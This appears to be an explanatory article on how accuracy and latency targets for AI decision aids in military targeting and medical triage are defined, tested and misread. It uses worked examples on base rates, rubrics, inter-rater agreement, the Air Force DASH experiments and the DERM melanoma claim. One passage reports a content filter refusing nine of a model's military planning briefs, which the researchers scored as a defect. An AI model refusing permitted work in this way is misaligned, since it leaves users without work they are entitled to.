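# Setting accuracy and latency targets for AI recommendations in safety-critical decisions, and what 95% accuracy guarantees

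## Accuracy, latency and performance targets in AI decision support

A decision aid is a computer system that recommends an action or judgement to a person, who then decides. Hospitals use decision aids to sort patients and scans by urgency, and armed forces use them to find targets and plan operations. Organisations that buy or approve these systems often set numerical targets for accuracy and response time. A typical requirement is "95% accurate, with an answer within five seconds". Many people know the 95% figure from statistics.

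*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces computerised decision aids to the 1970s, when they relied heavily on intricate decision trees, which are branching sets of rules. Developers now tend to train these systems on data instead of writing the rules by hand. That matters to anyone drafting a requirement, because an engineer can read a hand-written rule, but the practical way to learn how often a trained system is right is to run it on cases with known answers and count. Some systems turn sensor feeds and reports into a picture of the situation, while others, as the paper describes, generate and rank courses of action.

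### Recommending and deciding

American law treats software that advises a professional differently from software that decides for one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but Congress exempted some software that only supports health professionals. FDA (2026) applies the exemption to software that informs or influences a decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement. The professional must also be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on it. Under this reading, a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble for a doctor to consider can avoid oversight. If the same program predicts trouble in the next 24 hours, FDA regulates it as a device.

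Those two programs differ in how much time the user has. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, FDA's position is that software for time-critical decisions might not let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation. FDA has not defined "time critical", but five seconds would presumably qualify. A nurse or an officer with five seconds can accept or reject a recommendation but can hardly check it, so the person still formally decides but has little to go on except the machine's output. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) therefore advises commanders to consider the capabilities and limits of person and machine as a single system.

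### Where decision aids are in use

Battle management is the military work of tracking events in an area and assigning aircraft, ships and weapons to respond. US command headquarters around the world now use Maven Smart System, software that speeds up targeting. CSET reports that 20 people in an Army corps used it to do work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March 2026 that people would always make the final decision to shoot, and that AI tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

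Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, describes three linked software functions used in an experiment in Las Vegas in May 2026. The first proposes actions that forces could take against a target, the second ranks the means of carrying out each action, and the third adds the supporting forces that a full plan needs. Staff package the options for a commander with the authority to choose. One captain's impression was that his team, which had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking, could finish five or six in that time with the tool. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, published that July, the officer in charge said that analysis of the data was still under way.

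Triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency, is a common use of AI decision support in emergency medicine. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, evaluates an aid used in three American emergency departments. The aid uses a patient's age, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems to recommend an urgency level from 1 to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with a written explanation, and may choose a different level. After the hospitals introduced the aid, the share of visits at the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. The aid's own effect is hard to determine because the study was a before-and-after comparison and four of its eight authors have posts at the diagnostics company Danaher or its subsidiary Radiometer.

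A sound AI recommendation can leave decisions almost unchanged. In a randomised trial in Maastricht, doctors saw a machine-learning risk score after they had assessed the patient and made a preliminary plan. The score was good at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, but ReachMD, a medical education outlet, reports that treatment plans changed for only 1 of the 644 patients in the group with access to it.

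Medical imaging has some of the best-documented figures. In January 2026, the FDA cleared a new version of Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage, which checks CT scans of the trunk for eleven conditions, including appendicitis and liver injury (FDA, 2026). According to the clearance file, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics as *BriefCase-Triage*, the software notifies clinicians of suspicious scans so that they can open them sooner. It removes nothing from the reading queue, and clinicians remain responsible for viewing the full images.

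### Counting right and wrong answers

The basic measures are easiest to define on an example, and the one that follows is invented. A warship tracks 10,000 aircraft a month, of which 100 are hostile. For each track a decision aid either warns the officer on watch that the aircraft is hostile or stays silent. Suppose that investigators later establish what every aircraft really was. Their findings are the reference standard, the source of truth for scoring the outputs. Each track then falls into one of four groups:

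| | Aid warns | Aid stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile aircraft | 90 hits | 10 misses | 100 |
| Harmless aircraft | 490 false alarms | 9,410 correct silences | 9,900 |
| Total | 580 | 9,420 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases in which the output was correct. This aid's hits and correct silences total 9,500 out of 10,000 cases, so it is 95% accurate.

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the aid flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged, here 9,410 out of 9,900, or about 95%. Each measure uses a single row of the table, so neither changes merely because hostile aircraft become more or less common.

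Predictive value is the share of the aid's warnings that are true. The officer hears 580 warnings in the month, and 90 of them concern hostile aircraft, so the predictive value is about 16%. Predictive value depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are dangerous, which is 1% on this ship. If half of all tracks were hostile and the aid kept the same sensitivity and specificity, about 95% of its warnings would be true. An accuracy figure alone can therefore be badly misleading when dangers are rare.

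### Starting the clock

Latency is the time it takes to get a usable recommendation, measured either from the request or from the event that made a decision necessary. Suppose a ship's radar picks up an aircraft. Twenty seconds later, an officer asks a decision aid to identify it, and the answer appears four seconds after that. Latency is 4 seconds from the request, which meets a five-second requirement, but 24 seconds from the event, which does not.

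In July 2024, the FDA cleared an earlier BriefCase-Triage product that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs, usually caused by a blood clot. Its average time to notification was 26.42 seconds, compared with 78 seconds for its predecessor. This included fetching the scan, removing the patient's identity, uploading the images, analysing them and sending the alert to a desktop, but not the patient's wait for the scan or the delay before a clinician looked at the alert. Because the figure is a mean, a few alerts could have taken several minutes.

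Military developers report shorter times for some tasks. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports a time of less than ten seconds for recommendations in a 2025 experiment called DASH 2. Neither that figure nor the embolism aid's 26 seconds would guarantee an answer within five seconds, though the aid's time may be adequate for a scan that would otherwise wait much longer in a queue.

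### The parts of a requirement

A complete performance requirement specifies a quantity, the level it must reach, the conditions in which it must do so, and the test used to check this. The embolism study had all four. Aidoc set a level of 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. The conditions included adult patients, one type of chest scan, scanners with at least 64 detectors, and images of adequate technical quality. Aidoc tested the software on 499 past scans from six American sites, separate in time or place from the training data, and three senior radiologists supplied the reference standard.

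Sensitivity and specificity were both 94.39%, so accuracy was too, and the aid was right on about 471 of the 499 scans. Aidoc's product was therefore very nearly "95% accurate", although the required level was 80%. The study excluded scans badly distorted by movement or metal and scans with poorly timed contrast dye, so the 94% does not show how the aid performs on them.

An average can also hide poor performance on some cases within the permitted conditions. FDA's rules for this class of software, which Innolitics reproduces, therefore require enough test cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each one. An identifiable subgroup like this is called a slice. For the ship, one slice might be helicopters and another all tracks in heavy rain.

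DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, a US military news release, gives results from DASH 3, another experiment in the same series, but without most of this supporting detail. AI systems produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans passed. A buyer who wanted to make 97% a requirement would have to specify who judges a plan viable, against which opponents and in what weather. Staff in the experiment introduced weather effects by hand because the simulation could not fully include them. The buyer would also have to specify the software version, because in DASH 2 a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management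 speed and accuracy*.

An otherwise complete requirement can still mislead readers who mistake its metric for accuracy. The acceptance criteria for each of the eleven conditions in the 2026 clearance included an AUC above 0.95, as well as sensitivity and specificity above 80%. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that the software scores a randomly chosen scan with the condition higher than a randomly chosen scan without it. Because AUC measures how well the software ranks scans, a system with an AUC of 0.95 may have an accuracy well below 95%, depending on where its makers set the score that triggers an alert.

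Procurement documents often set two levels for one quantity, the minimum the buyer will accept and a better level the buyer would like. US defence buyers call these the threshold and the objective. The navy that owns the invented ship might require a sensitivity of at least 90% and an answer within five seconds, but hope for 98% and two seconds. Between the two levels, the buyer can trade one quality against another or against price. An aid that misses either minimum fails, even if it finds 98% of hostile aircraft but takes six seconds to answer. Strictly, only the minimum is a target, because a system must reach it for the buyer to accept it.

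### Three things written "95%"

The first is test accuracy, a count of correct outputs, such as the ship's 9,500 out of 10,000. It describes past cases as a group.

Statistical confidence concerns how precisely a test has measured something. FDA's summary gives the embolism aid's sensitivity as 94.39%, with a 95% confidence interval of 90.41% to 97.07%. If researchers repeated the study many times on fresh scans from the same source and calculated an interval the same way each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true sensitivity. The 95% describes the method of calculation and would be the same however poor the aid was. If the aid had caught only half of the embolisms in a test of similar size, Aidoc could still have reported a 95% confidence interval, of roughly 43% to 57%.

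A confidence score is a number that a model attaches to one answer, such as "hostile, 0.95". The triage aid that Levin and colleagues studied estimates each patient's probability of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission. It then compares these estimates with fixed cut-offs, the probabilities above which it recommends a given action. Because the model produces the scores itself, they are not evidence of its quality until someone has compared them with what happened. If 95% of the tracks that score 0.95 turn out to be hostile, the scores are well calibrated at that level, but a model's design does not guarantee this. The ship's aid could attach 0.95 to all 580 of its warnings even though only 90 are true.

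A supplier could truthfully report that a system is 95% accurate, with a 95% confidence interval for that figure, and the system could still give a score of 0.6 to the aircraft now on the screen. The officer has a few seconds to act on the system's recommendation or disregard it. What would have to be true for "95% accurate within five seconds" to justify relying on the system?

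## Deciding what counts as a correct recommendation

Before testers can calculate an accuracy figure, they have to decide what counts as one output, what to treat as the correct answer, and how to score answers that are partly right, missing or late. These choices can change the figure by ten percentage points or more, even when the system stays the same.

### The unit counted

On the invented warship, the unit is a track, which is one aircraft followed from detection until it leaves the area. Suppose the aid updates its judgement every ten seconds, follows an airliner for ten minutes, and labels it hostile for only the first minute. If testers count every update, the aid was right 54 times out of 60, or 90%. It was also right if they count only the last judgement on each aircraft, but wrong if they count only the first, which may be the one the officer acts on.

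The choice matters more when an aid proposes many options for the same problem. In DASH 2, the Air Force experiment of July 2025, software from each of two companies produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem, according to Henley. Suppose 70% of such a set is valid. The invalid 30% could be spread across all the problems, leaving each with plenty of valid options, or it could be every option for six of the 20 problems. The share of valid options is 70% in both cases. A commander would learn more from the share of problems for which the top-ranked option is valid.

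A buyer who specifies "95% accurate" also needs to say whether that applies to each step in producing a plan or to the whole plan. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), generating courses of action (the military term for candidate plans) is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's framework. If software got each step right 95% of the time, the errors were independent and nobody corrected them, only about 51% of plans would be free of error.

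### The reference standard

A label such as "hostile" is either true or false, though testers may struggle to establish which. They may have to rely on experts, as Aidoc relied on three radiologists to say which scans showed an embolism. Even then, two radiologists who disagree about whether an embolism is present cannot both be right.

Two officers who prefer different courses of action can both be right, because several plans may work. Testers therefore have no single correct answer to compare a recommendation with, and have to choose a substitute.

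One substitute is a panel of experts. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026) reports an "expert validation" in which three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated 15 answers from 1 to 5. On a question about the advantage of flying in pairs, two of the three language models averaged 4.67 and the other 4.00. With three raters, that gap is two points in total, so one pilot could have produced it by scoring the third model's answer more strictly.

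Experts can also write their standards in advance as a rubric, a list of requirements that a good answer must meet. For *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models in military decisions, three specialists in military law turned broad legal principles into checklists. A language model checks each generated plan against these checklists. A fixed answer key would not work because nobody can list every acceptable plan beforehand.

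A simulator can also serve as the standard. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army prototype that trains software to plan an attack by a squad of about ten soldiers. The software gains 5 points for destroying the enemy unit and loses 5 if its own squad is destroyed. It also gains 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed and loses 0.50 for each of its own. Anyone can rerun a simulation and get a score without convening a panel, but the score is only as good as the simulator and the point values. This simulator does not reproduce reconnaissance, so a plan that depends on scouting ahead gets no credit for it. Trading one soldier for one enemy loses only 0.05 points, and many commanders would object to that.

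### Judging by what was knowable

Suppose an airliner with a broken transponder descends towards the ship and ignores radio calls. The aid labels it hostile and recommends that the ship turn away and prepare its defences. The aircraft then climbs and flies on. The label was wrong, but the recommendation may have been right given what anyone on the ship could have known.

Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary published by the US Army War College, argues that a plan that fails may still have been the best available, and one that succeeds may rest on a spurious correlation. It makes sense to score labels against what turned out to be true, because the purpose is to learn how often they are right. Recommended actions are better judged on the information available at the time, by reviewers who do not know the outcome, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how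 predictable it was.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to a test of mission analysis, the stage of US military planning in which staff define the problem before anyone proposes a solution. In one of its invented crises, an intelligence summary attributes an event to Iranian proxies with moderate confidence. A brief that presents the attribution as confirmed loses marks, and would do so even if the attribution later proved correct.

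### Partly right, refused or late

In Henley's official account of DASH 3, participant Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen called some of the AI outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. A tester could count such a plan as correct, wrong, or 0.8 of a correct plan.

MA-Bench grades each brief against small yes-or-no requirements, 1,257 of them across ten scenarios. A brief earns 9 points for meeting a critically important requirement, 5 for an important one and 2 for a useful nuance, and loses 9 for a critically harmful mistake. Its score is its total divided by the most points it could earn.

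Suppose a brief is graded on one requirement at each of those levels and one critical mistake to avoid. If it makes the two most important points, misses the nuance and avoids the mistake, it scores 14/16, or 0.875. If it makes all three points but commits the mistake, it scores 7/16, or 0.44. Plain accuracy would be 75% in both cases, because each brief gets three of the four items right. The weights barely changed how the 20 tested models ranked, but a buyer deciding whether to accept a single product cares about more than rank.

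The best model got 62% of the items right. About 60% of the missed requirements were outright omissions, and only 1.6% involved incorrect or unsupported statements. An evaluator who looked only for false sentences would have missed most of these failures.

Refusals can change a result just as much. A content filter cut off nine of the 50 briefs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues scored those nine as delivered, which left the model in eleventh place with 0.428. Without them it would have scored 0.510, about level with the model in third place. They counted the refusals because a planning system that declines two crises in ten has a real defect. A missing answer is worse still on the ship, because the officer takes silence to mean that the aircraft is harmless. A test there should record a failure to answer separately from a decision not to warn.

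The definition of a correct recommendation also needs to cover late answers. Corbett treats any result that takes six hours or more as not viable, because small units often have only hours to plan. Similarly, under a five-second requirement, a correct answer that takes six seconds would count as a failure. Otherwise a supplier could report that 95% of answers were right and 95% were on time. If the wrong answers and the late ones were different cases, the officer would have received a right answer on time in only 90% of cases.

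### When the experts disagree

If a panel supplies the truth, disagreement within the panel limits what an accuracy figure can mean. Statisticians call the degree to which judges give the same verdicts inter-rater agreement. Suppose that two experienced officers separately grade 100 plans from the ship's aid:

| | Officer B: viable | Officer B: not viable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A: viable | 70 | 10 | 80 |
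| Officer A: not viable | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two officers agree on 80 plans. Each approves 80% of plans, so they would agree on 68% even if they chose which plans to approve at random. Both would approve 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both would reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

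kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. At 0.375, these officers share a standard only loosely, and the aid's score depends on how the tester combines their verdicts. The share of plans that count as viable is 70% if both officers must approve, 90% if one approval is enough, and 80% if the tester uses either officer's verdict alone.

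Real planners agree about as well as these invented ones. Four qualified military planners independently gave 190 verdicts each for MA-Bench and reached 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two judges. They split two against two on 26 of the 190. Each verdict concerned one narrow requirement with a written pass condition, so a panel asked only whether a whole plan is viable would probably have more room to disagree.

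### The DASH experiments

The best-known accuracy figure for AI-generated military plans comes from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a US Air Force series in which software developers work beside battle managers, build a tool within a week or two and test it in a simulated conflict. In the first event, battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then similar scenarios with the new software, and an assessment team compared speed and accuracy (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the battle managers always used the new software second.

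The three events of 2025 set different tasks:

| | DASH 1 (April) | DASH 2 (July) | DASH 3 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Identify possible, permitted and desirable actions against a target or other object | Choose the best weapon system for a known target | Build full courses of action |
| Developers | Four companies, one military team | Six companies, one military team | Six companies, one military team |
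| Operators | US and Canadian | US | US, Canadian and British |
| Speed | Average decision time fell sevenfold | Recommendations in under ten seconds | Under one minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
| Quality | Three times as many valid solutions; errors on par with people's | Errors on par with people's; about 70% valid for one company | 97% viable and tactically valid for the best system, 48% for people |

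(Dayton Daily News dates the first event to June, but captions on the official photographs say April.)

DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* gives an eyewitness account of DASH 2. The software turned each order into a ranked list of available weapon systems, often with reasons. Battle managers tried it in 45-minute simulations and helped shape the tools by telling the developers what to fix as they went along.

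The problems in DASH 3 were more demanding and included planning an airstrike, redirecting aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately put people under stress and outside their normal training, with one hour to solve problems that spanned several domains, such as air, sea and space. Most participants knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Participants also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew. The 48% therefore measures human performance under unusually difficult conditions, which matters if it is used as a benchmark.

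People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company whose software scored 97% had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form the software could use. The 97% therefore measures the software together with that preparation. It is also the best system's result, whereas the human figure is for people in general. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

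Breaking Defense says only that the Air Force evaluated the plans. The official accounts do not name the judges or define "viable" or "tactically valid". They also do not give the number of plans, so the 97% could mean 32 out of 33 or 970 out of 1,000. The accounts leave out how often the judges agreed, whether the judges knew which plans came from software, and how the other systems scored. In the follow-up experiment of May 2026, military operators served as "expert evaluators", according to Henley. Operators may have judged the 2025 plans as well, but no published source confirms this.

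Later reports have not filled the gap. DefenseScoop gives no viability figure for the May 2026 experiment, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) gives none for the event that followed.

### The eight-second plans

In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team behind DASH, told reporters that an algorithm had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. But the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", he said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. His example was a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for cloudy weather. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he calls the errors subtle ones, which an inexperienced checker could easily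 miss.

The general was talking about DASH 2. Both outlets identify it by name, and he said he had attended the start of DASH 3 only the week before. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the time as ten seconds but describes the same task, matching weapons to targets. The two experiments are easy to confuse because he called the results "courses of action", which the DASH 3 tools were built to produce.

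The eight-second plans and the 97% come from different experiments in one series, about two months apart. The later result does not refute the general's warning. The 70% was one company's score at choosing weapons, and the 97% was the best system's score at building whole plans, so the difference between them does not measure progress.

Even the gain in speed depends on what one counts. Ohlund said the machines in DASH 2 were sixteen times faster. The general's figures imply that they were 120 times faster at producing a set of options and 400 times faster per option, the latter being the number Breaking Defense calculated.

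### Whether plans can have an accuracy at all

Pfaff argues that measures of reliability suit classifiers but not systems that generate plans. An operator can in principle check whether a vehicle was an enemy tank, and engineers can retrain a model that gets it wrong, but nobody can check in advance whether a plan is right, and people may still disagree about it afterwards. He borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which do not. For mysteries, he would assess how well people and machines together "fit" their environment, meaning how well they pick up the relevant information, form plausible explanations and adapt as they learn.

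Researchers can use rubrics to grade plans, and they can test the graders. MA-Bench uses an AI model as its grader. On verdicts where a majority of the four planners agreed, the model matched that majority 78% of the time, a kappa of 0.54. Adding the model to the panel as a fifth member changed the panel's overall agreement only from 0.42 to 0.41. The researchers also tried two other AI models as graders, but neither met the standard they had set. A buyer could ask a supplier for the same kind of evidence.

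*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) reports that an automatic grader of data-analysis plans agreed with human experts 82.4% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another. But the developers had removed seven of the 33 rubric items to make the grader more reliable. Removing items that are hard to grade can raise agreement while leaving part of a plan's quality unmeasured.

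*RubRIX* (2026), which grades AI advice to caregivers, reports kappas of 0.75 and 0.86 in its checks. But in the main check, reviewers judged whether the grader's verdict was appropriate, which makes agreement easier to reach than blind grading does. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three AI graders of research plans had kappas of only 0.37 to 0.42 with one another, and less than 0.35 on questions such as whether a plan's rationale was well justified.

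Agreement is also weak evidence of correctness if the rubric is poor. In *RubricBench* (2026), annotators who used AI-written rubrics to choose the better of two answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An AI evaluator's accuracy fell from 83% with human-written rubrics to 54% with the AI-written ones.

MA-Bench has a good rubric by these standards, but its results still do not answer Pfaff. They show that the grader applies the rubric roughly as planners would, but not that a brief with a higher score is better planning, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge. To find out, they would need experts to judge whole briefs against the original documents. The grader's agreement with the planners' majority was also weakest on critically harmful mistakes, where errors matter most, with a kappa of only 0.21. The researchers attribute this to confusing wording, since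 a "pass" on those items meant that the mistake was present.

Pfaff is right that no test can certify a plan as the correct one, but he draws the line between classifiers and planning aids too sharply. Many claims inside a plan are puzzles with answers that testers can look up or calculate, such as whether an infrared sensor can see through the forecast cloud, whether the aircraft has enough fuel and whether the weapon can reach the target. The general's example was an error of this sort. Pfaff's proposal also leaves a buyer without a test, because it sets no pass mark for "fit".

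A buyer can instead ask for two figures. The first is the share of plans free of checkable errors, which is accuracy in the ordinary sense and can have a target such as 95%. The second is the share that a panel approves, reported with the panel's instructions, its rule for split votes and its kappa. If kappa is around 0.4, a difference of a few percentage points in the approval rate may reflect the choice of judges as much as the quality of the aid.

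## What 95% accuracy implies about rare dangers and single cases

Suppose testers have decided what counts as a correct output, and an aid's true accuracy, which a test can only estimate, is 95%. The aid will average five errors per 100 cases, as long as new cases come from the same mix as the test cases. Some batches of 100 will contain two errors and others nine, but a month of 10,000 tracks will produce roughly 500. To plan, a ship's captain can use this rate to estimate how many wrong outputs the crew will have to deal with, and can expect an aid that is 80% accurate on the same tracks to make four times as many.

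An accuracy of 95% tells us how many errors the system makes, but not which cases it gets wrong. The 500 errors could all be false alarms, or the system could have missed every hostile aircraft that month.

### Rare dangers

Suppose the ship's aid has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 95 of the 100 hostile aircraft, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 495. Of the 590 warnings, 16% are true, hardly more than with the earlier aid, which caught 90 hostile aircraft. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the predictive value for any base rate:

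predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

For the ship, the share of warnings that are true is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or 16%. With the same aid, the share would be 68% if one aircraft in ten were hostile and 2% if one in a thousand were.

The warnings still carry information. Before the aid gives any output, the chance that a track is hostile is 1 in 100. A warning raises it to about 1 in 6, which is a good reason to look harder at the aircraft but a poor reason to shoot at it. If the aid gives no warning, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,900.

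Testers can unintentionally produce a much higher predictive value. Because hostile aircraft are scarce, a test team might collect 500 hostile and 500 harmless tracks to measure both kinds of error well. In that set, 95% of the aid's warnings are true, so a buyer has to recalculate the predictive value using the base rate expected at sea.

Overall accuracy can conceal worse than false alarms. Here are four aids that the ship might carry:

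| Aid | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity and specificity | 95 | 5 | 495 | 95% | 16% |
| Misses half the hostile aircraft | 50 | 50 | 450 | 95% | 10% |
| Misses all of them | 0 | 100 | 400 | 95% | 0% |
| Never warns | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99% | No warnings |

A buyer who chose by accuracy would pick the aid that never warns.

### The 99.8% melanoma claim

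In early 2025 the British company Skin Analytics won European approval for DERM, an app that assesses magnified photographs of moles and other skin lesions and can clear patients without a doctor's check. The company's press release, *DERM makes medical history as world's first autonomous skin cancer detection system*, claimed a "99.8% accuracy rate in ruling out cancer", against 98.9% for dermatologists. The Associated Press repeated the figure in a headline, *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (2025). *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) opens with the same example, but there the claim is that the app can "detect" melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy, rather than rule out cancer.

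The number comes from NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), where it is neither accuracy nor a rate of detection. It is the negative predictive value for melanoma, meaning the share of lesions labelled "not melanoma" that really were something else. The company's own earlier announcement, *AI Shown to Outperform Human Experts for Skin Cancer Detection*, had used the correct term. The underlying counts cover 33,693 lesions from ten NHS pathways:

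| | Labelled melanoma | Labelled not melanoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 776 | 59 | 835 |
| Not melanoma | 5,973 | 26,885 | 32,858 |
| Total | 6,749 | 26,944 | 33,693 |

Of the 26,944 lesions in the second column, 26,885 were not melanoma, which gives the negative predictive value of 99.8%. Accuracy, the share of all labels that were right, was 82%, and 11.5% of the melanoma labels were right. A program that never labelled anything melanoma would have had an accuracy and a negative predictive value of 97.5%.

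The 82% would also be an unfair headline. The app is meant to decide which patients need a dermatologist, and some of the 5,973 false alarms may have been other cancers that did need one. Of the 59 missed melanomas, the app flagged 19 as some other suspicious lesion, so a dermatologist saw them anyway. Negative predictive value is a sensible measure for someone deciding whether the app can safely send people home, but the figure comes mostly from the base rate.

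The dermatologists' 98.9% comes from two older studies with a similar base rate. The raw data in NHS England's appendix show that the dermatologists in those studies missed 13 of 47 melanomas, or 28%. The app missed 7%. The patients differed, so the comparison is rough, but the dermatologists missed four times the share of melanomas that the app did, and the headline figures differ by less than one percentage point. The report suggests 99% as a safety standard for such apps. An app with the same number of correct all-clears could have missed 271 of the 835 melanomas, almost a third, and still have met that standard. NHS England also advises checking sensitivity and specificity.

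The evidence on this app also includes a 95% figure, which is its sensitivity. An independent review by Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, found that DERM could halve referrals to specialists while still identifying 95% of skin cancers. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from the body that advises the NHS on new technologies, gives a base rate of 6% among urgent referrals and cites studies in which the app's specificity ranged from 45% to 73%. With those figures, the app would be between 48% and 74% accurate, which is lower than the 94% accuracy of clearing every patient unseen.

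When a danger is rare, most warnings from human experts are also false. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* reports that 24.6% of the app's skin cancer warnings in a British service were correct, compared with 24.2% for dermatologists who assessed photographs remotely.

### The weakest slice

Hostile aircraft are one slice of the ship's tracks, and the same problem can arise in any other slice. Write *a* for overall accuracy, *w* for the slice's share of all cases, *s* for accuracy inside the slice and *r* for accuracy outside it. Overall accuracy is the weighted average of the two:

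a = w × s + (1 − w) × r

For a given *a*, accuracy inside the slice is lowest when the aid makes no errors anywhere else, so that *r* is 1. Solving for *s*, and remembering that accuracy cannot fall below zero, gives the worst case:

lowest possible s = max(0, 1 − (1 − a) / w)

| Slice's share of cases | Lowest accuracy in the slice if overall accuracy is 95% | If overall accuracy is 99% |
|---|---|---|
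| One half | 90% | 98% |
| One fifth | 75% | 95% |
| One tenth | 50% | 90% |
| One twentieth | 0% | 80% |
| One hundredth | 0% | 0% |

If helicopters make up 5% of the ship's tracks, an aid that is 95% accurate overall could be wrong about every helicopter. Most aids will do far better than that, but the overall figure doesn't guarantee it. An opponent who discovers a kind of aircraft that the aid often gets wrong can send more of that kind.

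An aid's sensitivity is its accuracy on hostile aircraft alone, so the formula also gives the overall accuracy needed to guarantee a given sensitivity. At a base rate of 1%, guaranteeing 95% sensitivity requires (1 − a) / 0.01 to be at most 0.05, so accuracy must be at least 99.95%. In a month of 10,000 tracks, that allows at most five errors, because every error might be a missed hostile aircraft. A buyer who cares about sensitivity would do much better to specify it directly.

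Accuracy can differ greatly between groups of real cases. McLauchlan, Jacklin and four colleagues, who all work for DERM's maker, report newer results for the app in *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, based on 90,236 lesions with a known outcome. DERM correctly identified 87% of the benign lesions that dermatologists recognised without a biopsy, but only 24% of those confirmed as benign by biopsy. An average over both groups therefore depends on the proportion of easy cases.

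Accuracy is also hardest to check in small subgroups. In NHS England's data, only 976 lesions, about 3% of the total, were on the two darkest of the six standard skin types. The app wrongly cleared no melanomas among them, so its negative predictive value was 100%. This is weak evidence of safety, because skin cancer is rare in people with dark skin and an app that cleared every lesion might have scored nearly as well. NICE therefore asks for a health professional to review the app's results for people with black or brown skin until more data are available. It left its recommendations unchanged when it last reviewed the guidance in March 2026.

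Errors can also be concentrated at one site. Of the 40 melanomas that the app did not send for review, 23 came from University Hospitals Birmingham, which supplied a third of the lesions. NHS England could not identify the cause but notes that the trust takes referrals from other hospitals, which may be relevant.

### Volume and chains

Five errors per 100 sounds tolerable partly because 100 is a small number. At 10,000 tracks a month, the ship's crew receives about 16 wrong outputs a day. With 95% sensitivity and specificity, nearly all of these are false alarms, but five a month, or 60 a year, are hostile aircraft that the aid misses.

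Over several cases, even a high success rate wears away. If misses are independent, the chance that this aid catches all of the next ten hostile aircraft is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A plan built in ten steps that are each right 95% of the time has the same 60% chance of being right throughout, just as the Air Force's 13 steps gave 51%. For the whole plan to be right 95% of the time, each of the ten steps would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

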